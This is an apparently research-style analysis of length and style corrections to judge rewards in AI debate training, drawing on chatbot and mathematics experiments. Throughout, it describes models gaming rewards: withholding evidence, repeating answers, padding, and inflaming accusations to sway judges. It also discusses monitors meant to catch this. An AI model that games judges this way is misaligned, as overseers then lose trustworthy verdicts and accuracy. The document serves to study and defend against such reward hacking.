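An adjustment that passes every test against known answers on existing arguments can still fail during training, because debaters rewarded with the adjusted verdict change their arguments to raise it. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on style-adjusted verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots and mathematics models trained on length-corrected scores, and from debaters trained on raw verdicts.

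### The adjusted reward

Let L be the judge's log-odds for a debater, z that debater's normalised length difference from the opponent, and γ̂ the estimated length coefficient. The adjusted reward is

R = L − γ̂z

Each additional style covariate adds another term to subtract. L and z both change sign when computed for the opponent, so the opponent receives −R and the game stays zero-sum.

A designer can also convert R back into a probability, σ(R). On the log-odds scale, moving a judge from 98% to 99% adds as much reward as moving one from 50% to 67%, so debates that are already decided get a lot of weight. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared the two scales on raw verdicts. After one round of training, debaters rewarded with the judge's log-odds won only 42% of their debates against debaters rewarded with the judge's probability. When the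 reward is a share of votes, as in the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, a unanimous vote has infinite log-odds. Adding half a vote to each side fixes this, so that an 8–0 vote has log-odds of 2.83.

Suppose the regression estimates a length coefficient of 2, and both debaters start with 100 words. One then pads its argument to 150 words, which raises z from 0 to 0.2. If the judge's true coefficient is also 2, the padding adds 0.4 to L and the correction subtracts 0.4. The regression doesn't include jargon, so jargon that sways the judge by 0.3 keeps its full effect.

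Now suppose the judge's true coefficient is only 1.2. The padding then adds 0.24 with the judge, but the adjustment still subtracts 0.4, so a debater who removes it gains 0.16. The debater has the same incentive to remove words that carry content.

| Change to the argument | True length coefficient | Change in judge's log-odds | Change in correction | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 50 words of padding | 2.0 | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
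| Add jargon at the same length | 2.0 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Remove 50 words of padding | 1.2 | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| Remove 50 words of evidence worth 0.10 | 1.2 | −0.34 | +0.40 | +0.06 |

In the last row the debater does better by withholding evidence that would have helped the judge.

For a fixed set of texts, a somewhat wrong coefficient makes the verdicts somewhat wrong, though many of the errors may not change the winner. Training on those verdicts rewards debaters for exploiting the error. Each unit of length changes R by γ − γ̂, where γ is the true coefficient and γ̂ is the estimate, so debaters write less when the estimate is too high and more when it is too low.

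Debaters that are copies of one model both learn to shorten their arguments to gain from the correction. If both have cut to 100 words, either can gain another 0.16 by cutting to 67, and the other can then gain by cutting to 44. This continues until a further cut loses more through missing content than it gains from the correction. When both are equally terse, z is back at zero and the correction subtracts nothing from either side. An analyst who looked only at the size of the corrections would miss that the judge now has much less to read.

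These errors matter more because of how training algorithms compare speeches. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates*, each training pair consisted of two speeches defending the same answer. Both speeches benefit about equally if the answer is true, so they differ mostly in how well they argue and how they present the argument. An error of 0.16 could easily be the largest difference between two speeches for the same side, even though it is less than half the effect of truth on a verdict (0.4).

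### Post-hoc Reward Calibration

A single coefficient assumes a particular relation between length and reward. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate the reward expected at each length and subtract it. They treat a reward model's score r(x) for an answer x as a calibrated reward plus a bias that depends only on length:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x)

To estimate the bias at a given length, they take the scored answers closest to that length and fit a straight line to them, giving nearer answers more weight. In the algorithm printed in the preprint, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), an answer at distance d has weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where D is the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood. An answer halfway to the edge counts for 0.67 and one at the edge for nothing. The procedure then repeats the fit several times with less weight on outliers.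 The height of the line at each length is the expected reward, written r̂, and the calibrated difference between two answers is

r(x₁) − r(x₂) − ( r̂(length₁) − r̂(length₂) )

For example, a 2,000-character answer might score 3.0 and a 1,000-character answer 2.4. If answers of those lengths score 2.5 and 1.7 on average, length alone predicts a lead of 0.8. The longer answer leads by only 0.6, so after calibration it loses by 0.2.

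The method needs no labels, but like Xu and colleagues' correction, it assumes that quality is unrelated to length. For cases where longer answers are better, Huang and colleagues offer a constant for subtracting only part of the estimated bias, but choosing it requires knowing how much of the trend reflects better quality.

They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, where a model must pick the better of two answers. The correction raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. (In the paper's chart, 3.11 is the gain from local regression alone, but in its text it is the gain from a version that applies the fixed penalty first.) Five models got worse, by about a point at most. The average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.293 to 0.023.

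In the training test, two chatbots each wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions. A reward model scored the answers, and each chatbot then trained on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction. The win rates below are AlpacaEval's length-controlled percentages.

| Chatbot and reward model | Win rate: raw reward | Win rate: fixed penalty | Win rate: local regression | Characters: before training | Characters: raw reward | Characters: local regression |
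|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,780 |

Calibration prevented most or all of the growth in length. The win rates are less informative because they come from a model judge and include their own length correction. Huang and colleagues also ran eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Average performance fell in every set-up, by 1.8 to 8.4 points with the raw reward and by 0.8 to 5.4 points with the calibrated one.

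These chatbots had little chance to exploit the correction because they wrote all their answers before training, and Huang and colleagues estimated the bias once, on those same answers. A debater trained with reinforcement learning writes new arguments after every update and can start writing at lengths where the fitted curve is wrong.

Fein and colleagues warn that such corrections may leave a link between length and score among answers to the same prompt, as happened with the fitted curve that Lamparth and colleagues tested. Reinforcement learning usually compares several attempts at one prompt, so it would be exposed to that link.

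### Corrections under continued training

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept training a model against a length-corrected score on mathematics problems, with no opponent. The reward came from a scoring model that had learned to predict whether a solution was correct from about 563,000 labelled solutions and stayed fixed during this training.

This scorer tended to give shorter solutions higher scores. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length had a correlation of −0.43. In an early training run that used the raw score as the reward, solutions became 73% shorter within 100 steps, while accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points.

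Li and colleagues used 512 labelled solutions to separate bias from merit. They measured how the score changed with length among the correct solutions and among the incorrect ones, averaged the two trends, and subtracted that average from the score. The adjusted score therefore still reflected that long solutions were more often wrong. An analyst without labels could not correct the score as well.

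Even so, it did not hold when the corrected score was the reward. Four runs applied different amounts of a similar correction. "Strength" is how much the correction varied among eight solutions to one problem, relative to the gap in score between right and wrong solutions. Accuracy is measured on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting model scored 21.2%.

| Strength of correction | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
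|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The model's solutions got shorter with no correction and longer with the full correction, under which 97% eventually reached the length limit. Each row is a single run of a different duration, and accuracy is noisy. A model trained on the correct answers peaked at 25.0% accuracy and finished at 21.7%. Despite the noise, the change in length closely followed the strength of the correction, and the run with the highest peak accuracy also had the largest fall.

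In that run the model also began repeating its answer, which the correction did not measure. The average solution stated its answer 1.8 times at the start of the run and 68 times near the end. This repetition tracked the loss of accuracy more closely than length did (correlations of −0.87 and −0.51). The scorer's average stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout, so comparing average reward with average accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

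Li and colleagues stopped the drift by replacing the corrected score with a yes-or-no reward. A solution earned 1 if its corrected score passed a cut-off and 0 otherwise, so scoring further above the cut-off earned nothing extra. Solution length then stayed within 13% of its starting value in three runs of more than 300 steps. The length correction was still necessary, because with the cut-off alone solutions became 20% shorter in 100 steps. On four benchmarks the resulting model averaged 41.1%, compared with 40.0% before training and 41.8% for training on correct answers.

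A debate could use the same method by giving a reward of 1 for an adjusted win and 0 for an adjusted loss. This would probably give less protection in debate, because copies of one model are evenly matched. Many verdicts would lie near the cut-off, where a small gain from style still decides which debater gets the reward. The method would also discard information. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates*, debaters trained only on which of two speeches the judge had scored higher lost 71% of their debates against debaters trained on log-odds.

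Other recent work on controlling length in chatbots is more encouraging. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning lengthened Qwen3-8B's average answer on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards within each group of answers kept the average at 1,178, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers first grew longer during training and then shrank. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained chatbots on several length-corrected reward models and found that removing length bias did not harm reasoning or knowledge. *CoLD* (2025) separates a length reward from a quality reward and recombines them to suit each query. This might work for debates in which some questions need long answers, if a designer could tell beforehand which ones.

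These methods were all used in settings without an opponent. In a debate, the other side also adapts and may learn to imitate whatever the correction doesn't measure.

### How trained debaters write

Debaters trained on raw verdicts change their style, though not always for the worse. *Training Language Models to Win Debates* trained Llama 3 8B on short-story questions in 2024. The final debater used 96% more quoted words than the version before self-play, and judge accuracy rose by four points. Consultants, who trained without an opponent, used about 70% fewer quoted words, though this figure was very noisy. In their second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first.

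If those extra quotations made speeches longer, a length correction to the reward would penalize them as much per word as padding. A designer could count only the words outside verified quotes, but a debater could then add irrelevant quotes without penalty unless the rules also limited the amount of quoted text.

The debaters' methods also worked on a judge they had not trained against. Their win rates with the training judge and with an unmodified GPT-4o correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests the debaters had not merely learned the quirks of one judge, although they could have learned a bias that both judges share.

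The 2026 mathematics debates by Kenton and colleagues are less reassuring. Early in training the critic, Bob, often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. He developed the same adversarial habits whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to attack. In their account for general readers, Kenton and colleagues add that Bob demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". When there was no limit on Bob's visible output, the accuracy of the solutions collapsed. In a three-turn version with a weakened judge, Alice also began to use bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob in her rebuttals.

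Correcting for length would have left most of this in place, and correcting for bold type would not have accounted for the accusations. z is also awkward to define in this format, because a full solution and a short critique naturally differ in length. Comparing each critique with other critiques of the same solution would make more sense.

Style tricks may generalise more easily than skill. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, generalisation to new problems got much worse for models trained on correct answers, but less so for models trained to win the judge's approval. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A trick that an adjustment fails to cover could therefore raise a debater's reward across the whole training set.

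Changing the rules of the debate does not reliably solve this either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models in a form of debate where an estimator evaluates competing provers. They report misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Keeping the correction accurate

The judge usually stays fixed during training, but an estimate of the length coefficient can still become outdated because debaters change what they put into their extra words. In the earlier example, the judge adds 0.5 for 100 words of empty elaboration and subtracts 0.3 for 100 words of filler, so an even mixture gives a coefficient of 0.1. Training soon removes the filler because it loses debates. Any additional 100 words are then all elaboration, for which the judge adds 0.5 and the adjustment subtracts only 0.1.

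Refitting the regression on recent debates would pick up this change. It needs no new verdicts and little compute, since Huang and colleagues calibrated 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. But debaters can exploit the old estimate between refits, and each refit without labels repeats the identification problem. If short concessions push the length coefficient up, the next round of training will favour short arguments for both sides. The truncation attack on AlpacaEval deliberately exploited the same weakness.

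*Unlocking the Critic* shows that a correction can become outdated in more than one way. The scorer's ability to rank solutions held steady for 300 steps, but the cut-off drifted. The share of solutions that earned a reward exceeded the share that were correct by at most about one percentage point at first, and by about five by the end. When Li and colleagues lowered the length limit from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens, they had to refit the correction, and the new fit removed the bias only after they scaled it up by a factor of 1.7. A debate designer who changes the word budget during training will probably need to refit the correction too.

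Comparing new pairs of renderings of the same argument avoids the identification problem. Suppose that at each refit a model rewrites 200 current arguments in a plainer style and the judge compares each pair in both orders. The 400 verdicts estimate the judge's style preference with a standard error of about 0.1 in log-odds. That is not much smaller than the 0.16 incentive in the worked example, and halving the error takes 1,600 verdicts. Fewer would be needed if the judge reported probabilities. Someone also has to check that the rewrites preserve the content, which matters more if trained debaters mix style and substance more tightly. The method still covers only the features that the rewriter changes. If the debaters have switched to accusations and the rewriter only shortens sentences, the adjustment leaves the reward for accusations in place.

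A word budget limits how much a debater can gain from an error in the length coefficient. If the estimate is 2 and the true value is 1.2, a debater free to write almost nothing against a 150-word opponent could gain nearly 0.8. If both must write between 70 and 150 words, the shorter debater can gain at most 0.8 × (150 − 70)/(150 + 70), or 0.29. A range of 80 to 110 words reduces this to 0.13. Debaters still have to leave out evidence that doesn't fit, and the budget doesn't control tone.

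A second judge that supplies no rewards can help detect when debaters exploit the training judge. If debaters keep improving according to the training judge but not the second judge, they are probably exploiting something peculiar to the first. This check needs one more verdict per sampled debate and no labels, but it cannot detect a preference that both judges share.

Periodic checks on questions with known answers can reveal a fall in accuracy whatever its cause, including habits nobody thought to measure. With 400 questions and accuracy near 75%, each check has a standard error of about two points. It would detect a large drop, but could easily miss a difference as small as the two points between debate and its baseline in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The checks need to start early and be frequent, because accuracy in Li and colleagues' most strongly corrected run rose well above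 its starting point before it fell. Researchers can also use the known answers to decide whether to apply a new correction, as in the anchor gate.

Designers with more labels can use some of them in the reward. Li and colleagues replaced the scorer's reward with the true outcome for a random half of solutions. On the other half, the share of solutions rewarded ended 2.6 points above the share that were correct, about half the gap reached without labels. This method requires known answers for half of all training attempts, and the labelled questions will tend to be the easier ones. Debaters could learn to argue honestly where the answer is easy to check and rely on style elsewhere, and accuracy on the labelled questions would not reveal this.
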